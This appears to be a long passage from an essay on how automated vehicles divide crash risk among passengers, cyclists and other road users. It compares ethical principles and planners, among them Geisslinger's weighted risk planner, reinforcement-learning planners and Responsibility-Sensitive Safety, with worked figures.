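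An error of a few percentage points in estimated survival chances can also decide whether one person or four probably die, and no planner estimates injuries that precisely. If the pedestrians had a 1% chance of surviving and the passenger 5%, Leben's car would swerve instead of braking, although swerving would kill about one person in both versions. If everyone it hit were certain to die, the lowest survival chances for the two options would tie, and a car that set aside one tied figure from each option and compared the rest would save the four pedestrians.

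A less extreme rule gives higher risks extra weight instead of counting only the highest. If the planner adds the squares of the risks, C has the lower total, 41 to D's 45. If it adds the cubes, D has the lower total, 182 to C's 225. Either version would accept the fifth trajectory, so this rule seems a better way to express concern for the worst-off than maximin. But someone has to choose the weight, and the veil of ignorance does not determine what it should be.

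### Passengers first

Option A halves the passenger's risk compared with C, from 2 to 1, and raises the cyclist's from 6 to 8. A's most practical defence is an argument about sales in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated version of Bonnefon and colleagues' survey paper. People say they would be less willing to buy a car if the law required it to sacrifice its occupants for the greater good, so such a law might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

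That argument works only if buyers would reject the car over the difference between A and C. Suppose a human driver would expose the passenger to a risk of 10 on the same pass. Option A removes 90% of this and option C removes 80%, so a buyer who understood the figures would have little reason to keep driving themselves. Berkey similarly thinks companies should explain how safe their cars are instead of offering to protect customers at other people's expense. In Krügel and Uhl's surveys, passengers accepted a more likely collision to spare others a worse one, which suggests this could work.

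Considering other people does not necessarily slow the trip. In one of Tolksdorf and colleagues' simulations, a car that minimised everyone's average risk sped up and merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well. When they could not, it slowed down and waited for a larger gap.

A second defence is that companies already sell large SUVs, which protect their occupants but make crashes worse for people in smaller cars, and few people think this is wrong. Berkey replies that selling them may be wrong. Making a product safer for its user usually harms nobody else, so people may approve of safer vehicles without noticing that these can endanger other people. In his view, companies should not sell safety relative to other road users.

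His Cliffside Road case shows how much harm a strict passengers-first rule could do. A human-driven bus carrying 31 people has swerved into an automated car's lane on a narrow road above a cliff. If the car keeps going, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of losing control and going over the edge. If the car drives into the rock wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying and the bus will almost certainly be safe. Protecting the occupant would result in about 28 expected deaths, compared with less than half of one if the car hits the wall.

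Berkey concludes that companies owe something to people who will never be their customers, even at some cost to profits. No company may be the first to sell cars that systematically prioritize their occupants. Once one does, he thinks its competitors are probably free to follow, because buyers would desert any company that held back and its restraint would protect nobody.

This makes the duty easy to escape, because a company has an excuse as soon as a rival breaks the rule, and outsiders can hardly tell from a car's behaviour whether one has. Berkey's reason for releasing the competitors from the duty also seems overstated. A company whose cars take option C lowers the cyclist's risk on every pass they make, whatever its rivals do. Its restraint is useless only if nearly all its customers leave, which is unlikely if they barely notice the difference. Berkey would prefer a law requiring every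 company to roughly minimise harm.

### Those who create the danger

None of these principles takes account of how the danger arose. Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that this matters a great deal. In his first case, three friends race home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a lorry. The driver cannot stop, so she can either hit them or steer onto the pavement, where a man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer towards him, even though doing so would endanger one person instead of three.

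In a second case, the three are marathon runners whom misleading signs have sent onto an open road. They too jumped a barrier into traffic, but they had every reason to think the route was closed. Kauppinen thinks the driver should now steer towards the one person, because nobody involved is responsible for the danger and the smaller harm is the better choice.

On his account, a person is responsible if she acted voluntarily, could have known that her action created a real risk of such a situation, and could have done something else without unreasonable burden. She is then "liable" to bear the risk, meaning that directing it towards her does not wrong her, whereas directing it towards an uninvolved person would. Being liable does not mean that she deserves to be hurt. The idea rests on a distinction between losing a gamble and suffering bad luck that one did nothing to bring about.

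Kauppinen applies this to passengers as well. A man keeps his automated car in good order, but freak circumstances send it off the road towards a woman sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her or drive into a ravine with him inside. He has done nothing blameworthy, but he chose to travel in a heavy, fast machine that might someday endanger somebody, while she was only sunbathing.

A human driver in the passenger's place might be allowed to save himself, since morality seldom requires people to give up their lives. But Kauppinen regards the programmer as a third party whose own life is not at stake, and who should therefore direct the risk towards the passenger. Because the passenger bears only slight responsibility, he and the woman might share the risk through a lottery, with perhaps a four-in-five chance that the car drives into the ravine and a one-in-five chance that it hits her.

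There is no basis in the argument for choosing four-fifths over nine-tenths, and a lottery that lets the car hit someone who bears no responsibility is hard to defend to that person. A lottery is less troubling in ordinary driving, because it only averages small risks. A fleet that took C on half its passes and D on the other half would give the passenger an average risk of 3, the cyclist 5.25 and the oncoming driver 2.

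Kauppinen wrote his principle for accidents that have become inevitable. If designers extended it to the overtaking example, D would look best, since the cyclist creates the least danger and D gives her the lowest risk. If she were riding at night without lights and looking at her phone, she would have a weaker claim to the extra room, and C would be easier to justify.

The main difficulty is that a car cannot detect who is responsible for a danger. The partygoers and the marathon runners make almost the same movements. To tell them apart, a car would need information about what they believed and what choices they had, which Kauppinen accepts automated vehicles will not have soon. Children add to the problem because a nine-year-old who runs out from a queue of cars has caused the danger but may not have understood it.

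Kauppinen suggests that human drivers might take over in places where judgments about responsibility matter, even if the total number of accidents rises. He thinks people are usually good at making these judgments, though he grants that they make mistakes, and in an emergency drivers have very little time to judge. Waymo's cars injure pedestrians much less often than human drivers do, so handing back control would probably injure many more blameless pedestrians than human judgment could spare.

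The principle could eventually count against human drivers. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (Bhargava and Berkey 2016) argues that under certain plausible conditions, driving a car yourself would become like driving drunk. The oncoming driver would then be creating danger he could have avoided, which would be a reason to give him more risk than the automated car's passenger. Only option A of the four gives him more. But if he drives himself because he cannot afford anything else, he has no reasonable alternative, so by Kauppinen's test he is not responsible.

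### Benefit and consent

All these principles assume that the car may expose the cyclist to some risk. Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks what could override it. He thinks a greater benefit to someone else is not enough, because that would allow people to exploit the person exposed. But requiring a benefit to that person would stop all traffic, because a resident of Stockholm gains nothing from any particular stranger's driving.

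Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks: you may expose me to the risk of your driving if I may expose you to the risk of mine and we both gain. But some people bear one kind of risk and benefit from another. Someone may live beside a factory whose products she never buys and use products from a factory that pollutes another town. So he widens the rule to allow exposing a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

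This rule is still too permissive, because it would accept a society in which one class did all the dangerous work and was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final rule also requires the system to be equitable.

The cyclist in the overtaking example cannot simply exchange risks with the passenger, because she could never endanger him as much as he endangers her. She may still benefit from the wider system if automated cars bring her deliveries or replace worse drivers. If a human driver making the same pass would expose her to a risk of 20, all four options improve her position. The choice among them then depends on what "equitable" means, which Hansson leaves open in what he calls a preliminary proposal. His rule is therefore more useful for establishing that the cyclist deserves a justification than for choosing a trajectory.

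Consent is a difficult basis for dividing risk. If the car needed everyone's actual consent, any resident could stop all driving in town. Hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions, leads back to the dispute over maximin, because people with different attitudes to risk would agree to different rules. Krügel and Uhl cite a paper by Hansson in support of a consensus on risk, but in it he doubts that either kind of consent solves the problem. *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* takes a more modest idea from Rawls, that the rules must be acceptable in principle to reasonable citizens with incompatible moral outlooks. This excludes justifications that only utilitarians could accept, but may leave several options.

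People may also consent to risk by using the road. *How does the method change what we measure?* suggests that road users accept a level of risk that depends on what they do, so a pedestrian on the pavement takes precedence over one who steps into the road. This is reasonable up to a point. A cyclist who sets out on a busy road accepts that someone may hit her, but she has not agreed to 8 units of risk when the car could have exposed her to 4.5. If cycling is the only way she can get to work, her consent means little.

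### When a small risk counts as a wrong

On a single pass, the difference between C and D is so small that the cyclist may seem to have no complaint. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights would itself violate them. If every chance does, nobody may drive through a town. If only chances above some threshold do, somebody must say where it lies. Nozick saw no natural place for a threshold in a tradition that treats even stealing a pin as a violation. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) tries to solve the problem by weighing the right not to be exposed to risk against the rights of the people who impose it.

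A similar problem arises for anyone who thinks that small harms should not add up to outweigh a large one. Kauppinen describes a driver who must risk either permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or starting a rockslide that will wreck a thousand parked cars. He thinks the driver should choose the rockslide, because property claims are too weak to count against a serious injury, however many owners there are. If a tiny risk of death counted as much as a death, the same reasoning would rule out any driving that saved time by endangering someone. Ordinary traffic is therefore permissible only if a harm carries less moral weight when it is less likely.

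Across a fleet, however, a small risk produces a fairly predictable number of injuries. Over 100 million passes, choosing C over D adds harm to cyclists equivalent to one and a half deaths, though nobody can know in advance which cyclists will be harmed. Hansson notes that societies spend far more on rescuing trapped miners than on preventing the same number of anonymous deaths, and finds the difference hard to defend when the suffering is the same.

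A driver who overtakes once can reasonably say that he imposed only a slight risk. A company that sets the rule for every car cannot use that excuse, because it knows roughly how many people its rule will injure. This does not show which option the company should choose, since option D also injures people, and more of them in total.

### Ordinary driving and unavoidable crashes

Some principles seem to fit crashes better than everyday driving. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. He limits this argument to dilemmas and bases it on how morality and law distribute responsibility. The rule would be far too strict for ordinary overtaking, where giving a cyclist more room often imposes some risk on an oncoming driver. For example, moving from C to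 D raises the oncoming driver's risk from 1 to 3.

*Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* likewise requires its model to adjust the calculation to how critical a situation is. This makes sense because an unavoidable crash poses large risks to particular people, and somebody may clearly have been reckless. The risks in ordinary driving, by contrast, are small and fall on a changing population, and usually nobody has done anything wrong.

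But these differences are mostly of degree, and a sharp switch between two sets of rules could do harm. Suppose a car minimises total risk until the chance of a collision reaches 10%, then protects whoever is worst off. It passes the cyclist as in C and makes room for her only after she wobbles, though the extra room would have helped most before then. The programmer also writes both sets of rules in advance, without knowing who will be affected, even in an unavoidable crash.

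In *Self-Driving Vehicles*, Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021) criticise the narrow focus on improbable dilemmas and discuss everyday trade-offs between safety and other aims. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) propose one formula for all driving situations, which combines total risk, priority for the worst-off and equal treatment. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) combines the same three principles. A single formula avoids the sudden switch, but its designers still have to decide how much weight to give each principle, and it leaves out responsibility unless they add a term for it.

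### Where the principles part

The serious dispute is between C and D. Few of these views would support choosing B, because D is safer for everyone. Few would support A either, because C has a lower total and is safer for both people outside the car.

Fault changes the answer under only some of these principles. If the cyclist is riding recklessly, Kauppinen has less reason to insist on D. Maximin still requires D because she remains the person at greatest risk, and minimizing total risk still leads to C. So a designer who thinks it wrong to protect a reckless cyclist by shifting risk to a careful driver has a reason to reject maximin, even if the car cannot yet distinguish reckless from careful behavior.

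Principles can also protect vulnerable people for different reasons. A motorcyclist has almost as little protection as a cyclist but can do far more damage to a pedestrian. If only vulnerability matters, the car should treat both riders similarly. On Berkey's reasoning, the car should give the cyclist more consideration because she endangers other people less.

Moving from C to D adds 2 units each to the passenger's risk and the oncoming driver's risk, but only the passenger could agree to the increase when ordering the ride. Kauppinen would let users choose to sacrifice themselves, though not to protect themselves at an innocent person's expense. A calculation of total risk counts the two increases equally, while a principle based on consent would favor a trajectory that placed more of the increase on a willing passenger.

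The largest disagreement may be over whether to judge each manoeuvre separately or a person's risk over a lifetime of travel. Some people are the passenger in some of these encounters and the cyclist in the rest. Those who are the passenger less than about 43% of the time are safest if all cars take D. Between 43% and 67%, C is safest, and above 67%, A is safest. Frequent passengers would therefore benefit from a passengers-first rule even after counting the days when they cycle.

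Option C still produces the least harm across the whole population, whatever the mix of travel. Berkey's argument that minimising harm also shares risk fairly works well where most people change roles often. It fails for a person who cycles everywhere for forty years, because under C she faces a risk of 6 on every pass and never offsets it by riding in an automated car.

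## Trajectory planners that distribute risk

Someone has to express these principles mathematically before a planner can follow any of them. The best-known attempt is the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues, posted as a preprint in 2022 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023. In their software, the dispute between options C and D is about what values to give a few weights.

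### From many trajectories to one

Ten times a second, the planner generates a set of trajectories for the next two seconds that differ in speed and sideways position. It estimates the risk to each road user on each trajectory, using a forecast of everyone's movements and the harm model described earlier. It then sorts the trajectories into four validity levels:

1. The car is physically unable to drive the trajectory.
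2. The trajectory leads to a collision if the forecast is right.
3. The trajectory avoids a predicted collision but exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, a ceiling that the designers set.
4. The trajectory is valid.

The planner considers only the trajectories at the best level available. If some are valid, it scores them with a cost function, a formula in which the lowest score wins:

J = J_risk + J_mobility + J_comfort

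The mobility term penalises slow progress and the comfort term penalises harsh movements. If no trajectory is valid, the planner drops both and chooses on risk alone. The risk term combines four principles. In the form given by Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his doctoral thesis, it is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

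J_B is the average of the n risks in the scene. J_E is the average difference between each pair of risks. J_M is the greatest harm anyone would suffer in any possible collision, raised to a power. J_R is the sum of each person's risk multiplied by r, a number from 0 to just under 1 that reflects how responsible that person is for the danger. The weights w set how much each principle counts.

Geisslinger calls J_M the maximin principle, but the rule that selects option D in the overtaking example compares risks, whereas J_M depends only on harm, not on its probability, so a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal collision counts as much as a one-in-ten chance. Because collisions are unlikely, harm is a much larger number than risk, and it is raised to a power to shrink it to a comparable size. With a power of 10, chosen here for illustration, a harm of 0.9 becomes 0.35 and a harm of 0.5 becomes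 0.001. The engineer who picks the power therefore also decides how bad an injury must be before J_M has much effect.

To set r, the planner works out where each road user could go without breaking the traffic rules. If a collision could happen only because someone left that area, such as a cyclist running a red light, that person counts as responsible for avoiding it. The planner always gives motor vehicles a small r because their mass endangers other people. Geisslinger leaves the values open, including how much worse running a red light is than forgetting to signal.

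### The responsibility term

In one version of the preprint, the last term of the formula is −w_B J_B, which repeats the symbol from the first term. The two terms would then cancel, and the planner would ignore total risk. This is a misprint, since the text describes a responsibility term and the version that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022 has J_R in that place.

The corrected equation still has a more serious fault. J_B is an average over n risks, but J_R is a plain sum, so the first and last terms together multiply each person's risk by w_B × (1/n − r). If there are ten risks and a cyclist's r is 0.3, her risk is multiplied by −0.2 w_B. These two terms then favor trajectories that put her in more danger, and only the other terms could stop the planner from choosing them. The preprint says that using the same weight for both terms rules this out, but as printed it does not.

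The thesis fixes the problem by dividing J_R by n. The multiplier becomes w_B × (1 − r)/n, which is always positive, so the planner gives a responsible person's safety less weight but never favors raising her risk. Geisslinger warns in the thesis that a badly designed responsibility term could make a car act to raise the risk to whoever broke the rules, which would amount to punishment.

### Choosing the weights

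The overtaking example shows how much the choice of trajectory depends on the weights. In the table, nobody is responsible for any danger and the worst possible collision is equally harmful on all four trajectories, so only the first two terms affect the choice. These are total risk, with a survey weight of 0.53, and equality, with a survey weight of 0.12.

| Option | Average risk (J_B) | Average difference (J_E) | Score with equal weights of 1 | Score with survey weights |
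|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.67 | 4.67 | 8.33 | 2.50 |
| B | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 2.65 |
| C | 3.00 | 3.33 | 6.33 | 1.99 |
| D | 3.83 | 1.00 | 4.83 | 2.15 |

With equal weights, which the preprint uses as an example, the planner chooses D. With the survey weights, it chooses C. If the weight on equality were more than about 1.17 times the weight on total risk, the planner would choose B, even though all three people are safer under D. Combining principles therefore does not by itself prevent levelling down, and equal weights only narrowly avoid it here.

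The survey weights come from an online experiment that Geisslinger ran for his thesis. Participants judged nine pairs of options as outsiders, without knowing anything about the two people at risk. In one question, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second unharmed. Option B gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1, the greatest possible. The total expected harm is 0.48 in both options, so the answer shows whether a participant cares more about sharing risk or about avoiding the worst injury.

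On average, the 247 participants whose answers Geisslinger kept gave 53% of the weight to total risk, 35% to the greatest harm and 12% to equality. The formula describes most participants' judgments quite well. For 81% of them, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, which would happen only about 7% of the time if people answered at random. But the participants were mostly young men, Germans were heavily overrepresented, and the weights varied widely from person to person, so Geisslinger accepts that the average is only a compromise.

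These weights are also difficult to transfer from the survey to the road. The survey questions used probabilities of tens of per cent and compared harms directly, without raising them to a power. On the road, a weight of 35% on the greatest harm has no definite meaning until an engineer chooses the power. The survey covered neither that choice nor how much delay a reduction in risk is worth. Geisslinger set the weight of risk against speed by trial and error, and that weight can determine whether the car overtakes.

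### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic scenes. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a "standard" planner that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risks to others, especially vulnerable road users, were much lower under the ethical one. The harm done in the simulated collisions differed less.

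In the thesis, Geisslinger repeated the test with the survey weights and also ran each principle alone. The table gives the harm from all the collisions in the 2,000 scenarios, where 1 is the greatest harm one person can suffer:

| Planner | Automated car | All other road users | Vulnerable road users among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Combined, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
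| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Even the selfish planner caused little more than half the harm of the standard one. Replacing the selfish planner with the combined one cut harm to vulnerable road users by 56% but raised harm to the automated car's occupants by 6%. Subtracting harm to vulnerable road users from harm to everyone outside the car shows that harm to people in other vehicles also rose, from 3.16 to 4.23. Pedestrians and cyclists therefore gained partly at the expense of people in other vehicles, and total harm fell by only 2%.

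The combined planner performed almost the same as one that minimises only total risk. The simpler planner did slightly better for every group except vulnerable road users, for whom the combined planner was better by 0.08. One severe collision can add almost 1 to these totals, so a single crash may account for gaps of a few tenths.

The greatest-harm rule is meant to protect the worst-off, yet it caused more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner did, probably because it ignores how likely each collision is. A car that avoids a very unlikely fatal collision by accepting a likely and slightly milder one will end up in many more collisions.

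Other road users in these simulations followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so one might roll slowly into the back of it. Because only the car could prevent a collision, there was no sensible way to test the responsibility term. Many of the scenarios were also deliberately dangerous. In a 2023 competition based on CommonRoad, the winning planners solved only 36% to 50% of them. The totals can therefore be used to compare planners but not to estimate crash rates on real streets. Geisslinger did not test the planner in a real car.

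### A ceiling on risk

The maximum acceptable risk affects whether the car attempts a manoeuvre at all. In one of Geisslinger's examples, an automated car comes up behind a slow scooter on a rural road with a stream of oncoming lorries. Without this limit, the penalty for driving below the target speed outweighs the risk, and the car overtakes. With a limit of one in ten million, the overtaking trajectories become invalid and the car stays behind, even without a specific rule about scooters or safe distances. The planner had to look two seconds ahead for this to work, because with only one second it could not properly assess the danger of overtaking.

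Across the 2,000 scenarios, adding a ceiling to the combined planner reduced total harm by up to 21%, from 15.21 to 12.00. This was a much larger improvement than switching from selfish to combined planning produced. The ceiling left each group's share of the harm largely unchanged.

The best ceiling was one in 100,000. A stricter ceiling of one in a million produced more harm (12.73). Geisslinger attributes this to the simulation, in which slowing down or stopping can cause a crash because nobody else brakes. But the planner's logic could have the same effect. Suppose it uses the survey weights in the overtaking example, and the ceiling is 5 units for any one person. Options A and C exceed it, so the planner chooses D, where the cyclist's risk is 4.5. If a regulator lowers the ceiling to 4, no option qualifies, so the planner considers all four again and chooses C, which raises the cyclist's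 risk from 4.5 to 6.

A real car could usually hang back instead. For cases where it can't, designers could have the planner choose the trajectory that exceeds the ceiling by the least, which here would be D.

A ceiling on the risk of each plan also does not keep the total risk low. In Geisslinger's model, harm is the probability of a serious injury, so a ceiling of one in ten million allows that much risk every two seconds. A car that was always at the ceiling would seriously injure someone about once in 5,600 hours, or 110,000 miles at 20 mph. Waymo's cars have had about one serious crash per 90 million miles. No car would always be at the ceiling, but the ceiling that worked best in the simulations was 100 times higher. A ceiling at these levels can prevent reckless manoeuvres, but the car's overall safety depends on how it behaves the rest of the time.

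### Principles out of context

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected to the planner within months, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they argue that some of the planner's principles have been taken out of context and may directly conflict in certain scenarios.

The second charge is true, as Geisslinger's own examples show. In one, the choice is between certain, maximal harm to two people and a 10% chance of a very slight injury to one of them. Under the equality principle alone, the first option is better because both people face the same risk. He regards such cases as the reason to combine principles, since each can correct the others' worst mistakes. But a weighted sum also requires deciding how much more total risk to accept for a given reduction in inequality. None of the ethical theories in the formula settles that,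 so he turned to a survey.

The objection that maximin is being used out of context applies best to J_M. Rawls proposed maximin for the basic institutions of a society, which is very different from using it in a term that ignores how likely a collision is. The simulations suggest that this difference also matters in practice.

Geisslinger and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply, but Geisslinger's thesis, submitted later in 2023, comes close to one. He writes that philosophers look for consistent and final solutions while engineers try to improve on what exists, and he offers the planner as a first suggestion. This is a reasonable defence of building the planner, but it does not justify any particular set of weights. Paulo and Kirchmair argue in a later book, reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, that the public has to make such decisions.

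The formula also leaves out considerations other than risk. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) judges trajectories by the reasons of the people they affect, including policymakers and society as well as road users. Some of them may care most about legality or social norms. For example, a driver behind the automated car may object if it overtakes illegally, even if this puts nobody at much risk.

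### Two estimates for every collision

Tolksdorf and colleagues, who object to Geisslinger's reliance on the automated car's own forecasts, assign two risks to every possible collision. The car's risk depends on its uncertainty about the other road user's movements and on the harm to its own occupants. The other road user's risk depends on how uncertain she is likely to be about the car's movements, and on the harm to her. From these they define three costs:

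- The egoistic cost adds up the car's risk from each nearby road user over the planning period and divides by their number.
- The altruistic cost does the same with the other road users' risks.
- The collective cost is the average of the egoistic and altruistic costs.

The planner then combines each cost with penalties for leaving the intended route or speed. Of the 683 scenarios, 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging traffic and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. The researchers set by hand whether other road users' uncertainty about the car was low, moderate or high. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned in front of an approaching vehicle, while the altruistic and collective cars stopped and let it pass.

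Collective planning raised the car's own risk by less than 9% and lowered other people's by up to 22%, while altruistic planning did worst overall. An altruistic planner gives the car's own risk no weight, so it will greatly increase that risk to reduce someone else's slightly. Other road users gained little from this, since their risk was not consistently much lower than under collective planning.

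Altruistic planning also ignores the car's uncertainty about other people. In the merging scenarios that assumed other drivers knew the car's path well, the altruistic car drove further than the egoistic one (99.7 metres against 92.6) and passed closer to the nearest vehicle (7.8 metres against 9.3, on average). The altruistic planner rated the gaps as safe because other drivers were confident about the car's path, even though the car could still have misjudged where those drivers were going.

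The researchers measured overall risk by the collective cost, so the collective planner had an advantage by design. It outperformed the egoistic planner most clearly when other drivers were least uncertain about the car. The researchers also simplified the severity calculation, which made the two perspectives more alike than the researchers expect them to be in reality. The experiment therefore shows more about differences in what people know than in how badly they would be hurt.

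The collective cost is ethically close to the rule of minimising total risk. It has no term for equality or for the worst-off, so in the overtaking example it would favour C. Geisslinger's best totals also came from minimising total risk, which suggests that most of the benefit in both experiments came from counting other people's risk at all. A car using the method on a real street would also need to estimate what each driver knows about it, and Tolksdorf and colleagues say that models for this are at an early stage.

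### A planner that learns by trial and error

All these planners calculate risk while they drive. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) instead uses the calculation as a training signal for a neural network. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually learns to choose those that earn more reward. It chooses a target speed, a sideways position and a time in which to reach them, and conventional software turns these into a smooth path.

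The reward favours steady speed, progress and comfort. Arriving earns 25 points, leaving the road or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15, and hitting a vehicle loses 10. A separate cost uses Geisslinger's terms for total risk, equality and greatest harm, without responsibility. Training then aims for the highest value of

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

The multiplier λ rises while the cost exceeds the limit, so the network loses more and more reward until it drives more safely. Dangerous moments are rare, so the training software replays them more often than ordinary driving.

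Li and Okhrin trained on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios that Waymo had released and tested on 75 others. For comparison, they trained networks with a selfish cost that counted only the car's own risk, and others in which they simply subtracted the cost from the reward, without a limit. The average risks were:

| Training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.082 | 0.398 |
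| Selfish cost subtracted from reward | 0.040 | 0.164 |
| Ethical cost subtracted from reward | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Selfish cost with a limit of 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical cost with a limit of 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

In a scenario with a cyclist ahead and congestion in the opposite lane, the network trained only on the reward tried to overtake through a narrow gap, while the one trained with the ethical cost and a limit stayed behind the cyclist.

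Li and Okhrin infer that protecting others also protects the car. That holds at two of the three limits they tried, but at the loosest limit the car's own risk was lower with the selfish network (0.025 against 0.031). The results also varied a lot between scenarios. The lowest figure in the last column, 0.071, has a standard deviation of 0.074.

Subtracting the cost from the reward led to almost the same driving whether the cost was ethical or selfish. Setting a limit on the cost instead led to a larger difference. So a designer can train a network on one principle and still get a car that drives much as it would have under another.

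The limit also differs from Geisslinger's ceiling because it applies to the expected cost over a whole drive, averaged across many drives, so a network can meet it and still put one cyclist at high risk. The reward contains ethical judgments too, since it penalizes hitting a pedestrian exactly as much as leaving the road. Even the selfish networks were trained with that penalty, so they were not entirely selfish.

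### Can an end-to-end planner have an explicit allocation?

In an end-to-end system, one neural network turns sensor data into a trajectory or into steering and braking commands. Li and Okhrin's system is only partly end-to-end, because it is given the positions of other road users instead of detecting them itself. A fully end-to-end network has no weight for equality that an engineer could look up or change. If it learns by imitating human drivers, it will tend to copy how they divide risk, including any habit of passing cyclists too closely.

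Training can push such a network towards a chosen allocation, but Li and Okhrin's results show that the outcome may follow the formula only loosely. Imitation scores are also a poor check on how a network drives. Dauner et al., in *Parting with Misconceptions About Learning-Based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that predicting a recorded human trajectory and driving in a simulation are misaligned tasks. Their very simple planner, which drew on rules such as following the centre of the lane, won a planning competition in 2023. Learned planners may have improved since, but a network can still match human trajectories closely on average while differing by the few centimetres that matter to a cyclist.

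A more definite approach adds a separate layer. The network proposes several trajectories, and a planner like Geisslinger's estimates their risks, rejects those above the ceiling and scores the rest. Engineers can then inspect the scoring weights and change them without retraining the network. But the layer can choose only among the trajectories it receives, so if they all pass close to the cyclist, changing the weights won't give her more room. The layer also needs its own forecast of other people's movements, which in Geisslinger's planner already comes from a neural network.

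Explicit weights do not guarantee the intended distribution either, as the results for the greatest-harm rule show. Engineers have to run any planner through many scenarios and add up the risk to each group, because a few drives are not enough to show how it distributes risk. Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners chose nearly the same trajectories in individual scenarios, but across 2,000 scenarios the selfish planner did more than twice as much harm to vulnerable road users.

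## Driving rules that limit fault rather than total risk

The planners described so far compare amounts of risk, so their designers have to decide how much weight to give different people's safety. Other engineers try to avoid that decision by giving the car rules about distance, right of way and braking. They design the rules so that a car that obeys them never causes a crash, though other people can still cause one.

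### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed in 2017. They wanted a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Like Goodall, they assume that hardware and software work properly. Their model has five rules:

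1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way when somebody fails to give it.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

The speed of the rear car is vᵣ, and the speed of the front car is v_f. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

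Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with illustrative values of ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.2 metres before it brakes and 22.2 metres while braking. The front car stops in 12.1 metres. The safe distance is therefore 17.3 metres, or about 1.2 seconds of driving at that speed.

A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. A situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too short, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains. Each vehicle must then make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. A car that has come too close from behind must brake, and cars that have drifted too close sideways must stop moving towards each other.

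The proof that this works is short. Two cars cannot collide until the distance between them becomes unsafe. At that moment the rear car still has just enough room to stop in the worst case, so a proper response either restores a safe distance or stops the car in time. The same reasoning applies each time the distance becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof of the rule for following another car and a way to turn the proved model into working code.

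In the model of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, there would be no collisions if everyone obeyed the rules and stayed within the assumed limits, a result they call "utopia". So all the remaining risk in the model comes from people who break a rule or exceed a limit.

### How the assumptions set safety and traffic flow

The rear car cannot determine how hard the car ahead can brake, so somebody has to choose a value for B. That choice affects road capacity as well as safety. The table changes one assumption at a time. The figures in its last column are calculated for cars that are all 4.5 metres long and follow at exactly the safe distance.

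| Assumptions at 50 km/h | Safe distance | Time gap | Vehicles per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 17 m | 1.2 s | 2,290 |
| Response time of 1 second | 28 m | 2.0 s | 1,530 |
| Front car brakes at 5 m/s² at most | 10 m | 0.7 s | 3,430 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 29 m | 2.1 s | 1,480 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the last assumption because it treats every car ahead as if it were already stopped, which would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for human drivers and for wet or icy roads.

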